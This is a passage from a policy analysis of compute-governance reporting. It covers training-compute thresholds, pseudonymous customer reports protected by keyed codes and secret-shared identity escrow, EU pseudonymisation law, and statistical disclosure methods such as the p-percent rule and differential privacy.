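Providers could limit ownership checks to larger customers by setting a lower, internal threshold. If a provider checked only customers above a tenth of the reporting threshold, a group would need more than ten separate companies to exceed the reporting threshold unnoticed at that provider. Smaller customers would not have to disclose their owners for this purpose.

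### The November 2026 threshold in FLOP

If the roughly 750 H100s that make up the November rule's threshold run for a year (31.5 million seconds) at 35% utilization, they do

750 × 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 8 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips to set off the US license requirement, use all of them on one model for a year, and still not have a model that the EU presumes to carry systemic risk. It would need about 15 months, so an 18-month window would show a crossing and a 12-month window would not. The assumed utilization matters just as much. At peak speed the same chips would do 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, so a provider that counts at peak would report this customer after about five months.

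An unrestricted company that trains a model for itself on 33,000 H100s for 100 days reaches ten times the EU's threshold but falls outside the November license requirement. The rules differ because they have different purposes. BIS wants to limit the computing power available to restricted companies for any use, including running existing models. Capacity is a suitable measure for that purpose, while total training FLOP is a better guide to how capable a new model may be.

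### How many customers each threshold would cover

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will pass the two best-known thresholds, extrapolating from a database of notable models kept by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends. They project that the total compute available for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year. They then assign a share of that compute to training and divide that share among models of different sizes, in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023.

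| Threshold | Released models above it, April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

These forecasts count models, but an overseer needs to know the number of customers. If we roughly assume that each developer will have released three models above a threshold, the median forecasts imply about 55 developers above 10^25 and 27 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Fewer would rent from an outside provider, because some of the largest have their own data centers. Unreleased models would add to the number, as would companies that substantially modify someone else's model, which Kumar and Manning leave out. If the threshold applies to each customer's total compute, the forecast is only a starting point, since businesses that only run models would cross it too. Still, a threshold on individual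 training runs would probably produce reports on dozens of companies, not thousands.

The same data suggest that authorities would miss little training compute by ignoring small runs. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of the training compute in Epoch's database, and models between a tenth and a hundredth of the largest accounted for another 8.6%. The database leaves out many small models, so the true share of compute used by small runs is somewhat higher.

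A fixed threshold covers more models each year as runs grow. Kumar and Manning therefore also consider a relative threshold, set at a tenth of the largest run to date. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But providers can only apply a relative threshold if someone publishes the size of the largest run, which its developer may regard as a trade secret. The authority could round the figure, for example to the nearest power of ten, but the threshold would then move in tenfold steps, and the number of reports would change abruptly each time.

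### The precedent of cash reports

US banks have long had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce this rule from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Financial institutions have recently filed around 20 million reports a year. Each names a customer, and the great majority of these customers have presumably done nothing wrong.

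The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and left it unchanged for more than 50 years, while prices rose nearly eightfold. The reports therefore came to include transactions that would have been far too small to report when the rule began. Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would raise the threshold to $30,000.

There would be many thousands of times fewer compute reports, and officials could read every one. But a fixed compute threshold goes out of date much faster than a fixed monetary one. Kumar and Manning cite estimates that the average compute used to train a model grows four to five times a year. At that rate, it increases eightfold within 18 months. A legislature that revisited the threshold once a decade would be far too slow, because each year of delay would add companies that the authority had no reason to follow when it chose the figure.

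### Better algorithms, reinforcement learning and inference

Growth makes a fixed threshold cover too many models, but better algorithms can also make it miss important ones. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute for the same result, so a model below the threshold today may match one that was above it two years ago. Egan and Heim argue for regular review for this reason. They add that a higher threshold could become appropriate if society gets better at managing the effects of AI.

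*Beyond Training* (2026) is mainly concerned with inference. Neither the EU AI Act nor Executive Order 14110 attaches any duty to compute used after training, yet developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it produce long chains of reasoning or many attempts at an answer. In the paper's illustration, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 in a model that relies on repeated sampling. The paper also notes that developers can stay below a training threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or expanding an existing model.

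Reinforcement learning happens after a model's initial training, and whether the model's many attempts at a task count towards the run depends on the wording of the rule. One of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for compute spent after initial training, alongside a limit of 10^24 FLOP for the total.

The usual reply to these problems is that authorities can update the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points to the EU, where the Commission can change the figure through a delegated act without passing a new law through the full Parliament. Updating the threshold works well for growth and better algorithms if officials do it often, but it does little to address inference, because a training threshold, however low, doesn't measure what happens after training.

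Counting all the compute a customer uses would solve part of the problem. Providers bill chip-hours the same way for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running a model, so a customer total includes all three without disputes over definitions. But this would reduce privacy, since the threshold would also cover companies that only operate chatbots. It would still miss a user who runs a modest model with a lot of compute on each of a few difficult questions, which could make the model considerably more capable on those questions while using very little compute in total.

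### When the customer matters more than the amount

Another objection is that some threats depend on who uses the compute rather than how much they use. The blog Interconnected argued this shortly before Executive Order 14110. US regulators would want to know if a terrorist group or a blacklisted Chinese company ran even a tiny workload on an American provider's chips in the United Arab Emirates, but that workload would fall below a compute threshold. The blog recommended constantly checking providers' customer lists against the government's sanctions and export-control lists.

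Egan and Heim accept part of this. They acknowledge that some specialized models that need little compute already raise concerns about biochemical weapons. But they argue that a threshold low enough to include these models would collect too much information to be useful, and they leave these risks to other safeguards. On export control, they reply that a few chips would give China no advantage over what it already has. That reply is convincing for a company that wants to build frontier models, but not for the terrorist group, where the only concern is who the customer is.

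List checks can be fairly private if the provider does them itself, comparing its customers with a published list and reporting only the matches. The government then learns nothing about anyone else. But every customer needs a verified name, including those who rent a single chip, and shell companies will not match. To address shell companies, Interconnected proposed automatically reporting any unknown new customer that starts using AI chips. This would put nearly every start-up into the government's files and lose most of the privacy that a threshold provides.

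A rule can also combine identity and quantity, and how it does so affects customers' privacy. The November 2026 rule requires a license only if the customer is both restricted and has more than a set capacity. Egan and Heim's scheme likewise has providers verify the customers above the threshold but report only those that fit a "high-risk" profile, for example because the source of their money is unclear. Requiring both conditions keeps the number of reports small, but it suits export control better than safety. A well-known American laboratory training the largest model in the world might not fit a high-risk profile, even though the safety argument for oversight is mainly about runs like that one.

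Banks must report large cash transactions and, separately, suspicious activity of any size. An authority concerned with both sanctions and safety could similarly require compute providers to check customers against sanctions lists, whatever the size of their runs, and to report very large runs by any customer. The run reports would not need ownership details, and the list checks would not need FLOP counts.

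## Can customers be reported under a pseudonym and named only with cause?

If reports on very large runs can omit ownership details, they may also be able to omit the customer's name. A compute provider could report that a customer, identified only by a code, has passed the threshold, and leave the name in identity escrow, to be released only under set conditions. The cryptography for this is old and mostly straightforward. The difficulties arise because very few companies rent compute on this scale and their provider always knows who they are.

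### From a name to a code

The provider starts with an ordinary identity check to verify the customer company and obtain its legal identifier. This could be the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that financial regulators introduced after the 2008 crisis. A public database lists the LEIs of more than two million organizations. The provider turns the LEI into a pseudonym. When the customer crosses the threshold, the provider sends the regulator the pseudonym, the date, the estimated FLOP and an encrypted copy of the customer's name, which the regulator cannot decrypt alone.

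Hashing a customer's LEI to make the pseudonym would not hide the customer from the regulator. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length and can't be run backwards, but the same text always gives the same string. The regulator could therefore hash every LEI in the public database and look for a match, which would take a laptop a few seconds. Making the hash slower barely helps. If each attempt took a second, the whole database would take about three weeks, but a list of the hundred companies that might plausibly rent 33,000 H100s would take less than two minutes. New York City made this mistake in 2014, when it released records of about 173 million taxi trips with the cabs' license numbers hashed. A software engineer recovered the numbers within hours because there are few possible license numbers.

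The solution is to mix a secret key into the hash, so that only someone with the key can compute the code for a given company. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, far too many to try. The regulator can still guess that a report concerns a particular laboratory, but it cannot test the guess against the code. This protection works only if the regulator does not have the key.

### One customer, one code

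All providers need to produce the same code for the same customer. Otherwise, a customer of four providers would appear in the regulator's file as four separate customers, and nobody could add up its use. Providers must therefore use the same key and start from the same identifier, because a single different character in the identifier gives a completely different code. For corporate groups, they must agree to use the parent company's identifier.

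Giving every provider a copy of the key would be risky, since one leak would expose every code. A safer arrangement is a separate key service, perhaps at a national audit office, that applies the key on request without learning the customer's name. It works roughly as follows:

1. The provider converts the customer's LEI into a number *h* by a public method, picks a random number *r*, and sends the service *h*^*r*.
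2. The service, which holds the secret key *k*, raises what it received to the power *k* and returns *h*^(*rk*).
3. The provider removes *r*, which only it knows, and is left with *h*^*k*, the customer's code.

The arithmetic uses a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work out *k* from the results. The service sees only random-looking numbers, and every provider gets the same code for the same customer. A provider could still request codes for companies that are not its customers and use them to find its rivals if it obtained the regulator's file. The service cannot see which names a provider asks about, but it can count the requests and question a provider that makes thousands.

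A shared code also weakens privacy, because it lets the regulator follow a customer over time. Suppose one code appears with 4 × 10^25 FLOP in March, 2 × 10^26 in September at another provider, and then not at all for a year. The regulator now has a record of that company's growth and its choice of providers. If a court case or the company's own announcement reveals the name behind the code, the whole record can be tied to the company. Even if the name stays secret, the size and date of a run may be enough to guess the customer, as the next section discusses.

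Changing the key every year would limit each history to a year, but it would also split any run that continues past the change. Reporting such a run under both the old and the new code would solve that problem but let the regulator rejoin the two histories. Another option is a different key for each authority, so that an American and a European regulator could not match their files by code. The European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's national privacy regulators agree on guidance, calls a limited circle of this sort a "pseudonymisation domain". It usually consists of the authorized recipients who process the data for a given purpose, as Stalla-Bourdillon explains in *Between Nuance and Caution* (2025). With separate keys, however, neither regulator would see a customer's total across both jurisdictions.

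### Five shares, any three of which open the envelope

The envelope needs its own key, and whoever holds that key can read the name. To avoid trusting one holder, the provider can split the key using a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. For example, the provider, the regulator, a court, an ombudsman and an allied country's authority could each hold one share, and any three of them together could rebuild the key.

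The method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola and two do not. The provider hides the key as the point where a parabola crosses the vertical axis, chooses the rest of the curve at random, and gives each holder one other point on it. As a toy example, let the key be 42 and the curve

f(x) = 42 + 7x + 5x²,

keeping only the remainder after division by 97. The shares for x = 1 to 5 are then 54 for the provider, 76 for the regulator, 11 for the court, 53 for the ombudsman and 8 for the ally. If the provider, court and ombudsman combine theirs, the standard formula for a parabola through three points gives

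2 × 54 − 2 × 11 + 53 = 139,

which leaves a remainder of 42. The regulator and the ally together have only two points. For every possible key, exactly one parabola passes through both points and that key, so their shares do not help them even to narrow it down. Real systems do the same with far larger numbers.

The provider should use a fresh key for each envelope. If all the envelopes shared one key, three holders who cooperated to unmask one customer could unmask everyone.

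A plain three-of-five rule also doesn't guarantee that the court is involved. Of the ten possible groups of three, four leave out the court, and one of those (provider, regulator and ally) leaves out the ombudsman too. If the law is to require a judge, the provider can split the key into two parts that are both needed to open anything, give one to the court, and divide the other so that any two of the remaining four holders can reconstruct it. The same method could make the ally indispensable. That matters because the other four holders may all be subject to one government, which could pass a law ordering them to open everything. But few governments would give a foreign authority a veto over their own enforcement.

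The shares are not the only way to a name, as the table shows.

| Party | What it holds | What it can learn alone | What would defeat the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Customer file, code, one share | Everything about its own customers | It simply tells someone |
| Key service | The key that produces the codes | How many codes each provider requests | It gives the regulator the key |
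| Regulator | Codes, FLOP, dates, envelopes, one share | Each code's history | It gets the key service's key, or two more shares |
| Court, ombudsman, ally | One share each | Nothing | Any three holders act together |

A regulator with the key service's key could compute the code of every plausible company and so identify customers without opening any envelopes. That key therefore needs at least as much protection as the names. Several institutions can each hold part of it and do part of the calculation, so that none ever has the whole key.

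### Grounds for unmasking

Crossing the reporting threshold cannot itself justify naming a customer, because the pseudonym would then protect nobody. A second, higher threshold would be simple to apply, but the largest developers would always be named. For export control, a provider could add a yes-or-no field to the pseudonymous report, stating whether the customer or its parent has its headquarters in a restricted country. A "yes" could justify naming the customer, though shell companies would still get a "no". An emergency, such as a model that appears to be out of control, is also a reasonable ground, but it is easy to abuse unless somebody reviews each use afterwards.

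A more useful ground for naming a customer would be an unexplained mismatch between a provider's report and what developers report about themselves. The EU now lacks provider records for checking developers' notices, and coded reports would supply them. If developers put their own codes in those notices, officials could cross off every matching report. Most of the remaining codes would probably belong to companies that run chatbots or many small experiments. The regulator could send them a question through their provider without learning who they are, and ask for the name only if the answer is unsatisfactory or never comes. Developers of large models would already have named themselves in their notices, and the pseudonym would protect the companies that a threshold on total use covers unintentionally.

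The regulator could decide for itself whether a customer should be named, but then it would be judging its own suspicions. If a judge decides, the regulator has to say which rule it thinks the customer broke and on what evidence, without knowing who the customer is. There is usually time for this, since a two-week decision leaves most of a 100-day run, though it would take up nearly half of a 33-day run on a larger cluster.

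Notifying customers before they are unmasked lets them object, but also lets them move the run or delete evidence. US wiretap law normally requires that people named in a wiretap order be notified within 90 days after the surveillance ends, though a judge can postpone the notice. A similar rule for compute would be a compromise, since customers would eventually learn of every time they were unmasked, even when it led nowhere.

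Officials could still subpoena the provider for the name of "the customer behind this code" and get it without any shares. The escrow therefore limits a government only if the law makes it the sole route to the name. A government willing to write that law could get much of the same benefit without cryptography, by letting providers keep the names and requiring a court order to get them. The escrow is most useful when the provider cannot or will not answer, for instance because it is abroad or bankrupt, or when it might warn the customer.

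Reporting customers under a pseudonym could also lessen a legal problem with the US proposal of January 2024. In *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that providers would have had to disclose contact and payment details that the Stored Communications Act protects. With a pseudonym, those details would stay with the provider unless the government obtained a subpoena. The pseudonym and the usage total might still count as records about a customer, so a court could find that even a pseudonymous report needs a clear basis in law.

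### The record of escrow

Cryptographers worked out the basic idea in the 1990s. *Identity Escrow* (Kilian and Petrank, 1997; presented at CRYPTO 1998) describes a scheme in which one party withholds its identity from another but hands over information from which an authorized third party could determine it, along with a guarantee that the third party can do so. After enrollment, the third party has no role until somebody needs to know who the first party is.

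That guarantee is valuable for compute oversight because a provider could otherwise put a false name or random characters in the envelope, and the regulator would find out only on opening it. The regulator could then ask the key service for the code of the name inside and see whether it matches the report. The scheme would also let a customer enroll with an independent body and stay unnamed even to its provider, which would appeal to a laboratory that rents from a competitor. But a provider has to check its customers against sanctions lists, and it might not want to rely on another body's checks when it is liable itself.

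The best-known real-world attempt at escrow was the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in 1993 for encrypted telephones. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of it. Every call carried a data field from which officials with a wiretap order and both halves could recover the key to the conversation. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that the receiving chip checked this field with only a 16-bit checksum. A user could try random fields until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average, and then make calls that officials could not decrypt. Few people bought the phones, and the government soon gave up on the chip. Blaze's discovery shows why the guarantee in Kilian and Petrank's scheme matters. The poor sales suggest that customers with an alternative will avoid a product with built-in government access.

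Not all key escrow was unpopular. *Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems* (Denning, 1997) lists designs including AT&T's Crypto Backup, which was meant for commercial or private use, where data owners may want a spare key. Some designs also allowed government access without making government agencies the only key holders. *Failsafe Key Escrow* (Kilian and Leighton, 1994) discusses systems in which users choose their own keys but share them among trustees, who can rebuild any user's key after a court order.

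Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998) made the main case against government access in *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption*, which examined plans by agencies that wanted to conduct covert surveillance. All eleven signatories joined four others to write *Keys Under Doormats* in 2015, after law-enforcement officials in the United States and Britain again asked for access to encrypted messages. The 2015 paper argues that escrow reverses the good practice of deleting keys right after use, adds complexity and therefore new flaws, and creates stores of keys that attract attackers. It also asks which governments would get access to a service with users in many countries.

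These objections apply only partly to names. Clipper put the contents of private conversations at risk, whereas a stolen compute escrow would reveal which companies rented a lot of chips. Their providers already hold that information, along with much more. There are also few customers, and access need not be secret or instant, so some of the reasons the earlier systems were complicated don't apply. The question about governments applies in full. A French laboratory that rents chips in Norway from an American provider could face demands from three countries, and giving an allied authority one share does not determine whose law decides when the laboratory's name is revealed.

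### Coded reports under EU law

In the EU, privacy law may or may not still apply to data once names are replaced with codes. The leading case concerns Banco Popular, a Spanish bank that failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It labeled each comment with a random code and passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, without the means to link codes to names. Some commenters complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, agreed.

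In September 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* that pseudonymized data are not personal data in all cases and for everyone. The data remained personal for the SRB, which had the names, but might not be for Deloitte. According to the copy of the judgment on the legal database Lexploria, the recipient must be unable to lift the protective measures, and the measures must actually prevent it from identifying people, including by cross-checking with other information. The SRB still had to tell people who would receive their data when it collected them, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

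A report coded with a plain hash would fail the second condition, because the regulator could reverse the hash in seconds. Even a keyed code might not put a regulator in Deloitte's position. In *Breyer* (2016), the same court treated internet addresses as personal data for a website operator that could legally obtain the names behind them through the authorities after a cyberattack. A regulator that can ask for an envelope to be opened also has a legal route to the names, by design. A university that received the coded reports for research, with no right to unmask anyone, could argue more strongly that they are not personal data. Stalla-Bourdillon adds that the Court considered only the intended recipient, not outsiders who might get hold of the data. For compute reports, the outsider to worry about is a competing laboratory, which knows the market better than the regulator does.

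The ruling matters little for most compute customers, however, because they are companies, whose codes and FLOP totals usually fall outside the GDPR whether or not anybody can identify them. The exceptions are individual researchers, one-person businesses, and the directors and owners in the identity file. A provider can keep most of these people out of the reports by putting only the company's name and LEI in the envelope. Trade-secret law and any confidentiality duties in the reporting rule protect the company itself, and these protections would have to cover the coded file as well as the names.

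EU lawmakers may soon write part of the ruling into the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for an organization that cannot identify the individual. The EU's data protection authorities objected in February 2026 that this went further than the Court had, according to the National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026). The member states' position of 21 October 2026 leaves the definition unchanged and adds an Article 25a on when pseudonymized data are personal, as Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains. The privacy group noyb argues that pseudonyms such as user IDs would then regularly escape the GDPR and that companies would largely decide for themselves whether their data are personal, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change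 on AI data use* (2026).

The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position, and EU leaders aim to finish the package by the end of 2027. The test in the member states' text is still whether the recipient has realistic means of identifying people, so the text would probably not exempt a regulator with the power to unmask customers.

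## What can statistics hide when only a few firms train at frontier scale?

Removing the name from a report does little to protect a customer's privacy if the remaining details fit only one company. Re-identification means working out whom an unnamed record describes by combining it with other information, and it is much easier among a dozen AI laboratories than among millions of bank customers. To reduce this risk, an authority can make the details vaguer or use totals instead of individual records. Both methods come from official statistics, where offices have long had to publish figures about industries with only a few large firms.

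### From four details to one company

A report on a training run can reveal which company carried it out without naming the company, because details that each fit several companies may together fit only one. Suppose the report gives the run's size, the month it ended, the region of the data center and the type of chip, and twelve companies could have carried out a run of that size. Perhaps eight remain if the data center is in North America, and six of those if the chips are Nvidia's rather than Google's. Two of those six may have released a new flagship model soon after the run ended, and only one of the two may have a cluster that could have finished the run in time.

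Four details that each rule out half the remaining companies are enough to single out one company among twelve. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies roughly 27 developers above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028, and five such details would be enough to single out one of them. Singling out one of 340 million Americans takes 29 halvings, and even that is often possible. Computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that the combination of birth date, sex and five-digit postal code was unique for 87% of the US population, though a later estimate was 63%.

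Outsiders can draw up a short list of likely frontier developers from public information, even though developers often keep their FLOP figures private. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* attributes the most powerful systems to "a handful of companies and research labs". To find models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI first examined developers known for large models, including Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It then searched public benchmark rankings for lesser-known laboratories whose models matched the weakest models known to exceed that threshold. For Europe, the Commission's published list of systemic-risk models would save outsiders much of this work.

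Outsiders can also track the clusters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced an open database that uses satellite images and public permits to estimate the compute, power use and construction dates of large sites. It includes Colossus 2, xAI's site near Memphis, Tennessee. According to TechSpot, Epoch's researchers saw completed battery facilities and connected gas turbines there, and cited Elon Musk's public statement that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were running. At 35% utilization and about 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP per second each, that many chips would complete 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. A report of a two-week run of that size in Tennessee would leave few candidates other than xAI, even if it omitted the company's name.

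This kind of detective work has limits, especially for rented compute, because a satellite image can show who built a data center but not which tenant is using it this month. Epoch's database is also incomplete. In a passage quoted on Poliverso, Epoch estimated that in November 2025 it covered only about 15% of the AI compute that chip manufacturers had delivered worldwide. The gap is presumably narrowing, since Epoch is looking for more sites worldwide. Competitors also have other sources. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a data-center model that also relies on satellite images.

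The standard defense is to make the details vaguer until each combination fits at least *k* customers, a property called k-anonymity. With twelve companies and *k* set at four, reports can sort customers into at most three groups. A report could then give the size of the run in one of three broad bands, but splitting even one band between two regions would leave a group with fewer than four companies. The authority would learn little more than that somebody had carried out a large run. If all four companies in a group were under the same restriction, it would also learn that the customer was restricted, but not which of the four it was.

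### When a rival subtracts its own figure

An authority interested in the industry as a whole does not need individual records. Providers could send their figures to a statistical office, which would publish or pass on only totals. But a total over a few firms can reveal one firm's figure, particularly to a competitor that knows its own.

In the following invented example, twelve firms in three regions use 1,000,000 units of compute, and the largest uses 300,000.

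| Region | Use by each firm (thousand units) | Regional total |
|---|---|---|
| North | A 300, B 130, C 20 | 450 |
| South | D 110, E 90, F 60, G 40 | 300 |
| West | H 90, I 70, J 40, K 30, L 20 | 250 |
| All | | 1,000 |

The simplest safeguard is a minimum cell size, under which an office withholds any total with fewer than, say, three contributors. With only two, each could subtract its own figure and find the other's exactly. North has three firms, so the rule allows the office to publish its total of 450. But firm B can then subtract its own 130 and learn that A uses at most 320, which is less than 7% above the true figure of 300.

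The p-percent rule is designed to catch this. Call the total *T*, the largest contribution *x*₁ and the second-largest *x*₂. The office withholds the total if

*T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁.

The left side is the smaller firms' combined contribution, which is also the error in the second-largest firm's estimate of the largest firm's contribution. For North it is 20. With *p* set at 10, the right side is 30, so the office withholds the total. South passes because its smaller firms contribute 100 and the rule requires only 11.

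Withholding only North's total does not hide it, since anyone can subtract South and West from the overall total and get 450. The office therefore has to withhold another total, which statisticians call complementary suppression. If it withholds West, readers learn only that North and West together use 700, and the upper limit B can put on A's use rises from 320 to 570. Protecting one firm has then required the office to withhold two of its three regional figures. It could instead publish ranges for the regions, but it would then have to round the overall total too.

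The p-percent rule assumes that B knows nothing useful about the smaller firms. That assumption is weak in the AI industry because of the public sources just described. If E could estimate the use of F and G to within 10%, it could subtract those estimates and its own figure from South's total and get D's use to within 9%. South would then no longer be safe at *p* = 10, even though nobody had published anything new about D. Some offices use a stricter version of the rule that accounts for such outside knowledge. Two firms can also defeat the ordinary version by pooling their figures, since B and C together can calculate A's use exactly.

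These rules keep a table's readers from learning a firm's figures, but the office that compiles the table still sees them. Firms therefore also need a guarantee that the office will not give their returns to an enforcement agency. US law confines the Census Bureau to statistical uses of the returns it collects, but in *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961) the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand the copies a company had kept of its returns. Congress extended the protection to such copies the following year. A law on compute statistics would need a similar clause for the returns that providers file.

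### Adding noise

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, allows an office to publish a total without knowing what readers already know. The office adds random noise, large enough that the published figure would be nearly as likely if any one contributor had been absent. Formally, a publishing method *M* has ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ only in the presence of one contributor, and for any set *S* of possible results,

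Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with a firm's data included as without it. Someone who thought there was an even chance that the firm was in the data could become at most 73% sure after seeing the result.

The amount of noise needed depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one contributor can change the true answer. The Laplace mechanism draws the noise from a distribution that peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its scale *b* is the sensitivity divided by ε, and its standard deviation is √2 × *b*. Moving the true answer by the full sensitivity then changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, the limit set by the definition.

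In the example, the largest firm can change the total by 300,000 units, so at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 424,000. A published total of 850,000 would be equally likely with the largest firm included (a true total of 1,000,000) or left out (700,000). The noise protects the firm but ruins the statistic. The published total would be off by more than 690,000 one time in ten, and negative nearly 2% of the time.

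| Published figure | Most that one contributor can change it | Standard deviation of the noise at ε = 1 | Noise compared with the true figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total for 12 firms (1,000,000) | 300,000 | 424,000 | 42% |
| Total for 5,000 customers, each capped at 1,000 (1,000,000) | 1,000 | 1,400 | 0.14% |
| Number of firms using at least 100,000 units (3) | 1 | 1.4 | 47% |

The customers in the second row use just as much compute in total, but each uses only a small share of it, so a little noise hides any one of them. Differential privacy suits statistics about the thousands of companies that rent a few chips, but a compute regulator has little reason to track those companies.

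The count in the third row needs far less noise than the total for the same firms, because adding or removing a firm changes it by at most one, however large the firm is. After rounding, the published count would be right 39% of the time and off by two or more 22% of the time. An authority could rely on it to detect growth from three firms to 20, but not from three to four.

The office also cannot take the 300,000 from the data, because agencies normally publish how much noise they add, and that figure would reveal the largest firm's use. It has to set a cap in advance and reduce any larger contribution to it. A cap of 100,000 lowers the noise to about 141,000, but it also removes frontier training use from the total. The total drops from 1,000,000 to 760,000 because the office cuts the contributions of A, B and D.

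A weaker privacy guarantee would make the total usable. Instead of hiding a whole firm, the office could hide any change of up to 30,000 units in a firm's use, a tenth of what the largest firm uses. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 42,000, or 4% of the total. Readers could tell that a very large firm was present but could not measure its use precisely. This may be the more sensible protection for most laboratories, since they keep their growth secret but not their existence.

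Each additional release weakens the protection, because the ε values of separate releases add up. Twelve monthly totals at ε = 1 have a combined ε of 12 for a firm that appears in all of them. To keep the whole year at ε = 1, the office would need twelve times as much noise each month. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 5 million units on a total of 1 million, and of 17 on the count. Yearly figures are therefore much easier to protect than monthly ones, but an authority would want monthly figures if it hoped to notice a large run while it was under way.

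### The 2020 census

The largest public test of this method was the 2020 US census. To keep individual answers confidential, the Census Bureau had earlier relied on techniques such as swapping records between areas. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, point out that the Bureau found older standards insufficient after it simulated attacks that reconstructed individual records from published tables and re-identified people. The Bureau said its attack on the 2010 tables had correctly identified about 52 million people. Critics including the historian Steven Ruggles replied that chance alone would produce many of the matches.

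The Bureau added noise to the detailed figures used for drawing voting districts but not to the state populations used to allocate seats in Congress, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). It set ε at about 19.6 for those detailed figures, far above the values in textbook examples, to keep the data accurate enough to use. An ε that high gives only a weak formal guarantee, although an actual attacker might learn much less than the guarantee allows.

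Some users still considered the figures too inaccurate. Columbia Gorge News reports that the noise tends to raise rural population counts and lower urban ones. Both Laplace noise and the bell-shaped noise the Bureau used are as likely to raise a figure as to lower it. The pattern probably came from a later step, in which the Bureau removed negative counts and made local figures add up to the exact state totals. Because the totals were fixed, raising negative counts to zero meant subtracting people from larger places. An office that published compute figures by region would face the same problem if it refused to print negative numbers.

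Republican officials in Alabama sued to block the method, but the case was dropped, and states drew their districts with the noisy data. In April 2026 a fellow at the Center for Renewing America, a conservative think tank, called the results "statistical fiction". Two months later the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned adding noise to anything the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. Under the order, the agencies should preferably coarsen data by rounding, grouping or giving ranges, and may suppress it as a last resort.

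The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) presents the change as a gain in accuracy and public trust but concedes that it can reduce detail for small areas and groups. John Abowd, the former chief scientist who led the move to differential privacy, told NPR that most political mapmakers would probably find the resulting 2030 data unusable. *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, by the privacy researcher Desfontaines, argues that banning noise leaves the underlying trade-offs in place. The ban has coincided with delays. The 2025 results of the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large annual household survey, came out six weeks late, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo*, and the next set has no release date.

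The order matters for compute oversight because these two are the obvious US agencies to collect confidential business figures. If either published compute statistics, it could not use the noise calculations above and would have to use ranges and withhold some totals. The ban would matter little for twelve firms, since noise on that scale is useless anyway, but it would rule out the best method for the thousands of small customers. The order does not cover the Bureau of Industry and Security.

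### What the EU publishes about its data centers

The EU already collects figures on individual data centers but publishes only totals. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), operators of sites with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment report each year to a European database. They give the site's name, owner, operator and municipality, the power demand of its equipment, its electricity and water use, and its data traffic. They do not have to report how many AI chips the site has.

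The Commission sees every site's figures, and each member state sees the figures for sites on its territory. The public sees the number of data centers, their size distribution, and their total power demand, energy use and water use for each country and for the EU. It also sees averages for efficiency and the use of renewable energy. Averages by type or size of data center appear only if the category contains at least three sites.

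This is a weak minimum cell size because it counts sites instead of companies, so three data centers with one owner would pass. The regulation also has no dominance rule like the p-percent test. It states no minimum for the national totals, so in a country with a single reporting data center, the national energy total would be that site's energy use.

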